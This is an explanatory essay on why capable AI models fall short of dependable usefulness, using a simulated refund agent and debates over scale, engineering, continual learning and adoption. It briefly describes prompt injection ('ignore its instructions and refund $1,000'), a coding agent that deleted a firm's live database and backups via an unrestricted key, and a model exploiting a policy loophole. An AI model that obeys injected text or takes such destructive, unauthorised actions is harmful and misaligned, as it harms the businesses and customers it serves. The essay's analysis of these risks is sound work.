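# Will more compute and engineering close the gap between what AI can do and how useful it is?

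## What separates a capable AI model from a useful one

The deployment gap is the difference between what an AI model can do under favourable test conditions and what it dependably delivers to the people who use it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can pass difficult examinations and write working programs, but firms that use them often find them awkward to operate, prone to fail after small changes, or right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such models "jagged" because they are expert at many hard tasks but deficient at others that most people find simple. Some researchers expect more computing power and ordinary engineering to remove these shortfalls, as they have removed others. Sceptics expect part of the gap to remain, or to close too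 slowly to change most jobs.

The dispute is hard to judge in the abstract because "useful" means different things in different jobs. One example is an online shop that wants software to handle its refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, that she wants her money back, and that her other order is on its way to an old address. An employee would check who she is, look up both orders, consult the returns policy, refund her, correct the address and write back. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit AI, because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

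### From trained model to refund agent

A developer first pretrains the model, adjusting it repeatedly on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. The model can then produce a passable returns policy or complaint, but it has no particular tendency to answer a customer. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, note that it may riff on a question or generate the sort of text that would appear around it on a website. Given the message about the lamp, it could well continue with a second complaint.

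Fine-tuning corrects this by retraining the model on a small amount of well-chosen data, such as people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies to requests instead of continuing them. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of the same name, improvements in AI increasingly come from such refinement after the main training. The shop could fine-tune the model further on its own past refunds, but most firms don't. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews and a survey of people who build such systems, 70% relied on prompting, which means writing instructions for an off-the-shelf model.

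A fine-tuned model can still be brittle, meaning that it fails because of small changes in wording, data format or surroundings that should not matter. For example, a customer who writes "the lamp arrived broken" gets a refund, while one who writes "the lamp doesn't work and never did" gets a link to the troubleshooting page. The model can also be inconsistent, because models usually draw each word at random from the likely candidates. The same message can lead to a refund one day and a refusal the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns developers that software may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

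A model that only writes text cannot issue a refund. For that it needs a harness (called a scaffold in older sources), the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and lets it work in many steps. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's policy and a list of available tools. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as "look up this order". If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply or reaches a step limit. A model in a harness is called an agent when it takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions.

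*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated shop of this kind, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. Seven of the tools change the records; the others look things up, do sums or transfer the customer to a person. The best agent tested, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, made several kinds of mistake. It picked the wrong replacement lamp from a long inventory. It exchanged one item when the customer had asked to exchange two, although the policy allowed only one exchange per order and told the agent to collect all the items first. When asked to correct the address on every order, it checked one and stopped. Some of these failures come from a lack of ability, which a better model might fix. A failure belongs to the deployment gap only if the model can do the task but does not do it dependably.

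The test shop also shows why missing context is easy to overlook. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agent's instructions, its success rate in the shop fell only from about 61% to 57%, apparently because it had been relying mostly on common sense about shops. In their airline version, where the rules are more arbitrary, the same change cut success from about 33% to 11%. A real shop will have both common-sense and arbitrary rules, and a demonstration on easy cases won't show which ones the agent is following. The exact scores need some caution, since *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that the benchmark still contains unsolvable tasks.

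A model's usefulness also depends on its interface. A customer cannot show a broken lamp to a model that reads images well if the chat window doesn't accept photographs. Cotra and Piper give the example of ChatGPT. Much the same underlying technology had already been available through a page full of expert settings, where mainly researchers used it. With a plain chat window, and marketing, it reached 100 million users within two months. A L'Oréal adviser once clicked through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code and now types a request, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), a trade-press report. But users may be disappointed for reasons other than the interface. Morris and colleagues point out that people may fall short of a model's test results because they prompt it poorly or because the test never resembled their work, and in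 the second case no redesign will help.

Connecting the agent to the shop's systems lets it see the order history and delivery record and make payments, but it also opens the shop to attack. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. This attack, which engineers call prompt injection, can work because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message in the same stream of text and may obey the message instead. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* cautions that even without an attacker, a model may share more private data than anyone intended.

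The shop can put a filter in front of the model, but where it puts the rules matters more. In the test shop, some rules are part of the tool's code, so an attempt to exchange an undelivered order returns an error whatever the model has concluded. Other rules are written only in the policy, and the model may not follow them. Jer Crane, who founded the car-rental software firm PocketOS, learned the difference when a coding agent deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had found an access key with no limits on its use, and it didn't need confirmation to delete the data. Crane wrote afterwards that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

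The last requirement is human review. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks a tool such as "cancel order" as needing approval, and the run pauses until a person accepts or rejects the action. Anthropic's sample refund task has the agent verify the customer's identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation. Someone has to set that limit and take responsibility for refunds above it. These difficulties lie outside the model. The shop also needs staff who can take over a conversation halfway through. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a state rule, in force from 1 January, that will require businesses to try to connect a chatbot's customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back.

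A model can also fit an organisation poorly for more ordinary reasons. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an essay on running AI models as a service, point out that a supplier can change a model without changing its name, so the agent a shop tested in the morning may not be the one it runs in the afternoon. They cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor how their models performed in use. A stronger model does not always fit better either. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and used it to help a passenger. A shop might not want its agent to do the same with a returns policy that has lasted for years because no employee looks for loopholes in it.

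### What could close a gap

Scale means putting more computing power and data into a model and training it more efficiently. Engineering, which Cotra and Piper call "schlep", is the human work of making a given model usable through prompting, fine-tuning, tools, checks, interface design and integration. Users can also change their own processes to get more value from the technology, which economists call co-invention. The line between scale and engineering blurs when a laboratory spends heavily on computing power for fine-tuning. A new product also often changes both the model and the software around it, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change closed the gap. The plausible repairs for the refund agent are as follows.

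| Kind of gap | More scale | Engineering by developers | Changes by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor interface | Better handling of vague requests | Redesign the chat window and the staff screen | Train the staff |
| Missing context or tools | Very little: the shop's orders are in no training set | Connect the databases, add tools | Clean up the records, write down unwritten rules |
| Brittleness | Less sensitivity to wording | Test with rephrased requests, standardise the data | Put a form in front of the chat |
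| Inconsistency between runs | Hard to predict | Add checks, fix the order of steps in code | Send borderline cases to staff |
| Weakness against hostile input | Better recognition of tricks | Cap the amounts, restrict permissions, filter messages | Watch for unusual payouts |
| Poor fit with the organisation | Very little | Log every action, record each change of model | Rewrite procedures, assign responsibility |

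### Three claims that sound alike

"The gap will close" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the gap will shrink, so next year's refund agent will make fewer mistakes than this year's. A stronger claim is that it will shrink enough for the shop to pay refunds that no employee has looked at. The strongest is that this will happen soon and at a cost worth paying. People often offer evidence for the weakest claim as if it proved the other two.

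Anthropic's Project Vend shows how far a capable model can be from a useful one. The company had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and in the first phase the shop lost money. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but that people could still manipulate the model, so it still needed supervision. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" "remains wide". Cotra and Piper's thesis that engineering alone could make models of GPT-4's class much more useful within five years likewise does not imply that those models could issue refunds without human review.

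The accuracy an AI model needs for unattended work depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, not on its test score. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their research on agent reliability, puts the requirement for high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. For a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, that is between ten wrong refunds a month and one every ten months. The shop may well accept lower accuracy, since a mistaken $20 refund is not a catastrophe.

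Rabanser and colleagues also expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before. They have not shown this, and they say they could be wrong about the pace. If they are right, the same effort prevents fewer errors each time. Going from 90% to 99% spares the shop 900 wrong refunds a month, the next tenfold cut spares it 90, and the one after that spares it nine. The expense might still be justified, because at some point the shop can stop paying people to check, and most of the savings may come then.

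### Checked work and unattended work

An agent can save labour long before then if an employee checks its work. Suppose that handling a refund from scratch takes six minutes and checking a draft takes two. If the agent is wrong in 30% of cases and the employee redoes those, the average refund takes 3.8 minutes, so the agent still saves more than a third of the labour. Without review, the same agent would get 3,000 of the month's 10,000 refunds wrong. This is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the paper behind the post by Rabanser and colleagues, treats human review as a backstop that let coding assistants spread despite their faults, and notes that a customer-service chatbot doesn't have one.

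The calculation assumes that the employee catches the mistakes. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and the employee catches nine in ten of those errors, 50 wrong refunds a month get through, which most shops can tolerate. But an employee who has just approved four hundred correct drafts may not read the next one closely. Checking can also take as long as doing the work, as with a disputed delivery, and then the agent saves no time.

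The shop also has options between the two. It can let the agent pay small refunds alone and send large ones to a person, or send a person only the doubtful cases. Sorting by amount is easy, but sorting by doubt requires an agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. Reliability for unattended work means behaving consistently, withstanding disturbance, failing predictably and keeping failures mild. If an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, and all of those involve damaged goods without a photograph, it can handle everything else by itself. But if the same 5% could fall anywhere, and the agent is fully confident when it is wrong, an employee has to read every refund.

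## The argument that compute and engineering will close the gap, and two objections

Cotra and Piper set out an early version of the optimistic argument in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, their 2023 essay on Planned Obsolescence. They did not lay it out formally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scale improves language models on nearly every test of skill and nearly every useful task.
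2. Engineering makes a model of any given size more useful.
3. Each makes the other worth more, because the same technique gains more when engineers apply it to a larger model.
4. Many people with a lot of money are working on both, so the field will keep moving even when a particular approach fails.
5. Therefore systems built on language models will become much more useful within a few years, and engineering alone could bring major economic change within a decade.

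The evidence for the first premise is mostly test results. On college-level multiple-choice questions, from abstract algebra to business ethics, GPT-2 scored the equivalent of an F-minus in 2019, and GPT-4 scored a B-plus four years later. Cotra and Piper credit most of this improvement to scale.

For the fourth premise, they discuss Auto-GPT, an early agent that repeatedly prompted itself towards a goal set by its user. It worked badly, and users complained that it kept finding reasons to do more research and rarely got round to the task. But well-funded companies such as Imbue and Adept were already working on such faults, and the argument doesn't depend on any one of them succeeding. They were right not to rely on a single company, since Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of his colleagues in 2024, while other companies went on building agents.

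### Chain of thought

The main example for the third premise is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model produces its text one word at a time and can't go back. If its first word has to be the answer to a sum, it must do the whole calculation in producing that word. Writing the intermediate steps first lets it use each step to produce the next. The refund agent could write down the delivery date, the deadline for returns and the number of days between them before deciding whether the customer qualifies.

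Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether showing a model worked examples helps it solve primary-school word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Google's largest model, PaLM, solved 18% of the problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. Small models gained nothing or did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. Cotra and Piper compare the technique to a scratchpad, which helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old. They also imagined a model with two streams of output, one for its thoughts and one for its answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked much like that.

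Still, one example gives little support for a general rule. Some engineering helps weak models more than strong ones. For example, a form that asks for the order number and the reason for the return greatly helps a model that misreads rambling messages but barely helps one that reads them well.

These premises also don't establish that the deployment gap will close, because scale can raise both what a model can do and what it dependably delivers. Suppose that last year's model could handle 80% of refunds under test conditions and dependably handled 60% in the shop, while this year's can handle 95% and dependably handles 75%. The shop is better off, but the gap is still 20 points. Given the third premise, the gap may even be widest just after a new model comes out, when there is more ability to draw out and engineers have only begun. On a fixed task the gap must shrink eventually, because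 no model can handle more than 100% of refunds, but there is no such ceiling across all the tasks that people might hand over.

### How the predictions stand

Cotra and Piper's essay contains several predictions that one can check, although only two of them have a definite year.

| Prediction in 2023 | When it falls due | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 will do much better than GPT-4 on most tests of understanding, reasoning and science, and probably create much more economic value | On release, February 2025 | Right about tests, wrong about value |
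| The same will happen again with GPT-5 | On release, August 2025 | Right about tests, though size was not the main cause |
| Large gains from scale will continue for at least two more factors of ten | No date | Hard to isolate, because laboratories changed their training methods at the same time |
| Agents and other systems built on GPT-4-level models could be much more useful in five years | 2028 | Supported in tests, open in ordinary use |
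| Language models will probably bring major economic change even if nobody trains a larger one than GPT-4 | 2033 | Not directly testable, because laboratories did train larger ones |

GPT-4.5 is the most instructive case because it showed that a larger model was not by itself a more useful product. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it the company's largest model so far and reported a score of 71% on graduate-level science questions, against 54% for GPT-4o, an improved successor to GPT-4. But o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 80% on the same questions, and 87% on competition mathematics against 37% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers that July. Models did keep improving overall, as forecast. GPT-5 was far stronger than GPT-4, though the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI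 had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

The prediction about agents concerns old models with new software, so the successes of newer models aren't evidence for it. It may never get a fair test outside the laboratory, since a firm has little reason to keep improving an agent built on GPT-4 when it can switch to a better model.

### Unhobbling and its missing unit

A year after Cotra and Piper, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument with numbers in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and adds up growth in computing power and growth in efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a laboratory needs for the same result. He then adds a third source, "unhobbling", which means removing a limit that keeps a model from using abilities it already has.

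| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | From GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| The two together | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent that works like a colleague |

The last row has no numbers because Aschenbrenner found unhobbling the hardest part to quantify, so he offers comparisons instead. Fine-tuning on people's ratings made a small model as popular with raters as an untuned model more than 100 times larger. Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on mathematics and reasoning than a tenfold increase in computing power. A harness let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 without one on short programming problems. He concludes from such comparisons, which researchers call compute-equivalent gains, that unhobbling has mattered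 about as much as the other two sources.

These comparisons don't share a unit. Computing power is a count of arithmetic operations, and efficiency is a ratio of two such counts. The value of an unhobbling technique depends on the task used to measure it, so a hundredfold gain in raters' preference can't be added to a tenfold gain in mathematics. Some engineering, such as connecting the refund agent to the order database, can't be converted at all.

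The word also makes failures easy to explain away, since one can always suppose that the model has the ability and something is hiding it. Engineers can test that claim only by drawing the ability out of the same model. Aschenbrenner gives one good example, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's agent tasks, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. With the fine-tuning it had on release it reached 20%, and with better fine-tuning, tools and a harness it reached nearly 40%. Engineering alone produced a large gain, although the resulting agent still failed more often than it succeeded.

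His forecast for 2027 rests on three further improvements. The first is onboarding. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team, and he suggests putting that background into the model's context. The second is using a computer as an employee does, with email, shared documents and video calls.

The third is longer thinking. If a person thinks at roughly 100 words or word-fragments a minute, the few hundred that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of human thought, and several million would equal months. In the board game Hex, researchers found that about 16 times more computing power during play could replace ten times more in training. Aschenbrenner reasons that if something similar held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking might improve them about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4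 did. But a game of Hex has a clear winner, whereas a refund agent that thinks for an hour about an ambiguous policy may have no way to check its answer.

Laboratories have since made progress on all three. Models now reason before they answer, operate browsers and read far longer documents than GPT-4 could. The sceptics' most forceful objections are about onboarding.

### When AI does the engineering

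Cotra and Piper assumed that people would do the schlep. Many optimists now add a fifth premise, that AI will supply much of this labour, so the number of engineers will no longer limit engineering. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the same idea to answer people who think some missing ability is many years away. He argues that once AI outdoes the best programmers, research speeds up, and an innovation that seems due in 2032 arrives in 2028.

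An unsigned comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes how more compute and engineering could close the gap without any single brilliant agent. Tens of thousands of copies of a model would work for customers, and some would record the tasks they keep failing. Other copies would build practice exercises for those tasks, and the lab would train the next version on them. The system might need 1,000 times more data than a person to learn a skill, but it could collect that data faster than a person learns. The commenter concedes that this approach has a limit, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win one.

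Programmers at AI laboratories already use coding agents widely, but the share of code that a model writes is too narrow a measure of this premise. Someone must still decide what to build, work out why it fails and check the result. If those steps take most of the time, even fully automatic coding speeds up the whole project only a little. For example, if coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before. Laboratories that sell coding agents also have a commercial interest in reporting a high share. For the refund agent, much of the delay comes from outside coding. An AI might write the connection to the payment system in an afternoon, but the shop could need months to agree on who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

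In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) finds the premise implausible for a different reason. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. He also notes that laboratories are paying to train models in office skills such as making slides, which would be pointless if they expected automated researchers to solve learning soon. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory that expected a breakthrough in three years would still want to sell something useful in the meantime.

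### Does scale make the engineering obsolete?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave a reason to doubt that the gains from engineering last. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, only to see progress stall after early gains and general methods that could use more computing power overtake their work. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

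If Sutton is right, the second and third premises need a qualification. Engineering that complements the current model may be useless to the next one. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, improved large models' results for about two years. Laboratories then built the same idea into the models by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length without the prompt, which made the instruction to work step by step largely unnecessary.

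The refund shop should expect the same of any engineering that substitutes for a model's own reasoning, such as worked examples, hints about sarcastic customers and a fixed order of steps. But some of its engineering gives the agent access or limits its authority. A more capable model still can't look up an order without a connection to the database. The shop may raise the $100 limit on refunds for a better model, but it will probably keep some limit, as it does for its employees. Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision, where programs didn't need permission or company records, so we can learn little from them about this kind of engineering.

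Expecting a better model can also delay engineering. If a project takes six months and a new model will make it unnecessary in eight, the shop gets only two months of benefit from the project. Waiting may be sensible, in which case scale slows engineering instead of reinforcing it.

Scaling now involves more handwork than Sutton's lesson would suggest. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that laboratories spend billions of dollars on having doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and sample answers for the skills they want models to learn. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' rules by hand. Patel adds that the benefits of more reinforcement learning are much less predictable than those of pretraining, which followed a smooth trend over many orders of magnitude. He cites an estimate by the philosopher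 Toby Ord that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because Ord pieced it together from a few published charts, but the optimists have no well-established public trend to cite against it.

### Slow uptake as a sign of a missing ability

The two main objections both start from the observation that firms have been slow to hand work over to AI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) thinks this is because models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, which nearly every employee has. He had spent many hours trying to make models do small writing tasks for his podcast and rated them five out of ten. That would be acceptable from a new assistant, who would improve within weeks, but a model's abilities stay the same unless someone retrains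 it or rewrites its instructions.

Patel compares rewriting the instructions to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and fails, and the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has also never played. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become. Patel does find that a model picks up his style partway through a long session, after he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it loses this when the session ends.

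His December 2025 essay extends the point with a story about a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training program for each would cost more than it saved, whereas someone can simply show a person what to do.

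Patel then rejects the usual explanation for slow uptake, that new technologies take a long time to spread. He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes says that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost any mental work people can) could do whatever they do. Patel adds that such an AI would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and a firm that had vetted one copy could trust the next. He concludes that if firms aren't hiring AI in this way, the models aren't good enough.

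Patel's argument doesn't establish that continual learning is what present models lack. Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* criticizes economists who can't conceive of AGI as anything but another machine, and he has no quarrel with people who simply doubt that it is near. His point about immigrants is therefore about a future AI. Patel reverses it to show that present models aren't AGI, which few people dispute. Those models might equally be held back by unreliability or difficulty using software.

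The example of immigrants also supports the argument less than it first appears to. A foreign-trained surgeon may spend years on examinations and supervised practice before she can operate in a new country, however quickly she learns. And when an employee makes a mistake, a firm can use contracts, references, insurance and courts to deal with it.

Patel's evidence from revenue also needs correcting. He says the laboratories' revenue is four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. That would be less than $10 billion, and OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025. A gap of about a thousandfold would still support his argument. But revenue understates a product's value to its users when sellers compete on price, and Patel describes the competition between laboratories as fierce.

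#### Lambert and Mowshowitz

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that a model doesn't have to learn the way a person does. If developers store what happened in earlier sessions and put the relevant parts into the model's context, it can behave as though it had learned, without further training. On this view, continual learning is largely an engineering problem, so Cotra and Piper's argument still covers it.

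Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar case in more detail in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel had complained that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other. He adds that if a model learns Patel's style from a few paragraphs, Patel could give it a collection of such paragraphs at the start. In the saxophone example, he says, the teacher can supply much more than notes, including tools and programs, and can send in the identical student as many times as she likes.

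Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underrates what employees cost to train. An American doctor needs a university degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many other workers earn their employer nothing for years. Firms have had little reason to invest that much in one AI model when a better one will soon replace it. If progress stalled, the investment would become worthwhile. This is a good answer to the claim that present models would never transform the economy, but Mowshowitz mostly describes what a capable team could do and doesn't show that anyone has turned a five-out-of-ten assistant into a nine that way.

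Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, doubts the diagnosis. In mid-2025 he thought most AI failures in software work came from confusion and poor agent skills, which would have been a problem even on the first day of a job. He thinks human learning differs from AI learning in degree. People are better at judging whether they have done something well and learn more from each attempt, but AI is improving at both.

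Both sides have made specific forecasts. Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, and that by 2032 one will learn on the job as well as a person. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both. Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel they expected an agent that could do the tax job by the end of 2026.

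#### Memory and continual learning in 2026

Researchers are pursuing two routes. One leaves the model unchanged and gives it more to read. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, the amount of text that models can take in at once has been growing about thirtyfold a year, and models are getting much better at using it. If a job generates 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a day, a context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of it. Epoch AI warns that this could be slow and expensive without further progress in hardware and methods. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that context and stored notes can replace retraining for most practical purposes, but its author only sketches the training method and has not tested it.

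The other route changes the model itself as it works. The usual difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model already knew. NVIDIA published a method called TTT-E2E that keeps training a model on the text it is reading, so that it absorbs the gist without storing every word. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They report that it kept improving with longer texts without slowing down as other methods do, and they suggest that a basic solution to long contexts may arrive in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites this kind of research as a sign that the problem is closer to being solved than most people assume.

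These results are more about memory than about learning a job. A model may get better at predicting the next word of a long document without getting better at refunds, and an agent that can look up last month's mistake may still repeat it. A fairer test would be to give the refund agent a month of staff corrections and then count its errors on new cases, with the model and the rest of the harness unchanged. In December 2025, Patel predicted that a laboratory would release something called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real but partial progress, with human-level continual learning another five to ten years away. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view of the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic.

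### Organisations and safety as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability research described earlier, defend the explanation that Patel rejects. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper, distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people change how they work. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a developer then has to fit it to a particular job, and an organisation has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. Factories took decades to make similar changes when they adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if the methods keep improving quickly.

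In work where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, safety limits how quickly AI can be put to use. Their example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed treatment for sepsis, so some of its apparent skill came from detecting what the doctor already knew. More computing power would not have exposed this. Someone had to try the tool on real patients and wait to see who fell ill and who recovered, and a better model would not shorten that wait.

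Aschenbrenner has the best reply. He agrees that integrating today's models takes a lot of work, and thinks it may well take longer than unhobbling them. In that case, before firms finished adapting to the intermediate models, they would skip to a "drop-in remote worker" that reads the same documents, uses the same software and answers the same messages as the staff. Firms already know how to employ people remotely, so they would have little to reorganise, and the economic value of AI could jump. If so, the slow uptake of today's awkward tools is weak evidence about the uptake of better ones.

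This is convincing for work that a firm already gives to outside contractors and can easily correct, such as drafting reports. New firms could also organise themselves around such an agent from the start and compete with older firms that are slow to change. The argument is less convincing where someone must hold a licence or accept liability. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been deployed with access much like an employee's. A firm that wants to prevent this must restrict and monitor the agent, which means reorganising its work.

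### Where the predictions differ

All three views are compatible with better models and slow uptake over the next year or two, so seeing either would not favour one view over the others. The views differ about less common cases.

| What one might observe | Cotra and Piper, Aschenbrenner | Patel | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers spend two years improving an agent but keep the same model | It becomes much more useful | It levels off well short of an employee with two years' experience | It improves, but the firm benefits only as fast as it reorganises |
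| A model learns on the job as well as a person | Useful, though context and tools may have done much of this already | Firms of all kinds take it up very quickly | Uptake stays slow where mistakes are costly |
| Harmless work that depends on local habits and taste | Automated once the model has enough context | Automated late | Automated early |
| Dangerous work that is the same everywhere | Automated early, unless the law delays it | Automated early | Automated late |

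The last two rows show the difference between the objections most clearly. Editing a podcast to its host's taste needs no licence, and a bad edit hurts nobody, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives little reason to expect delay, though Patel's gives a strong one. The opposite is true of checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, because the work is much the same in every pharmacy and mistakes can hurt people. The refund desk is a poor test because it involves both local habits and other people's money. If a shop still employs people there in 2030, that could be evidence for either objection.

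## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because one uncorrected mistake may spoil everything that follows. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. It would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. If a refund takes ten steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would mishandle about 960 of the shop's 10,000 refunds a month.

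The same arithmetic also supports the optimists' case, because a small improvement per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the agent has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, although its accuracy on single steps has risen by less than one percentage point.

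Only mistakes the agent fails to fix count here. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, reads the error message and corrects it loses a minute but can still finish the task. So p depends partly on the harness, which determines whether the agent sees the error message.

### One success or all of them

Engineers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts and the attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, while pass^4 is 0.5^4, or 6%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test four drafts and keep one that works, but a shop with four customers who all need the same refund needs every attempt to succeed, so it should use pass^4.

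Real attempts at the same task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) would be only 65%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) would be 35%. Such an agent is more consistent than its average suggests, but retrying would not let it complete more than about two-thirds of the tasks.

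### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the compounding argument in terms of time instead of steps. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need, and proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If so, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), where T50 is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Radioactive decay follows the same formula. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

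Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent can complete at any chosen success rate p:

t = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The longest tasks an agent can complete with 80% reliability are about 32% as long as its T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% reliability the figure is about 1.4%, and for 99.9% it is about 0.14%. An agent with a T50 of 16 hours could therefore complete tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

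Suppose a firm wants this agent to do eight-hour tasks correctly 99% of the time. Eight hours is half the agent's current T50, which would have to grow 34-fold, to about 550 hours. That is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months if T50 doubled every four months and about 36 months if it doubled every seven.

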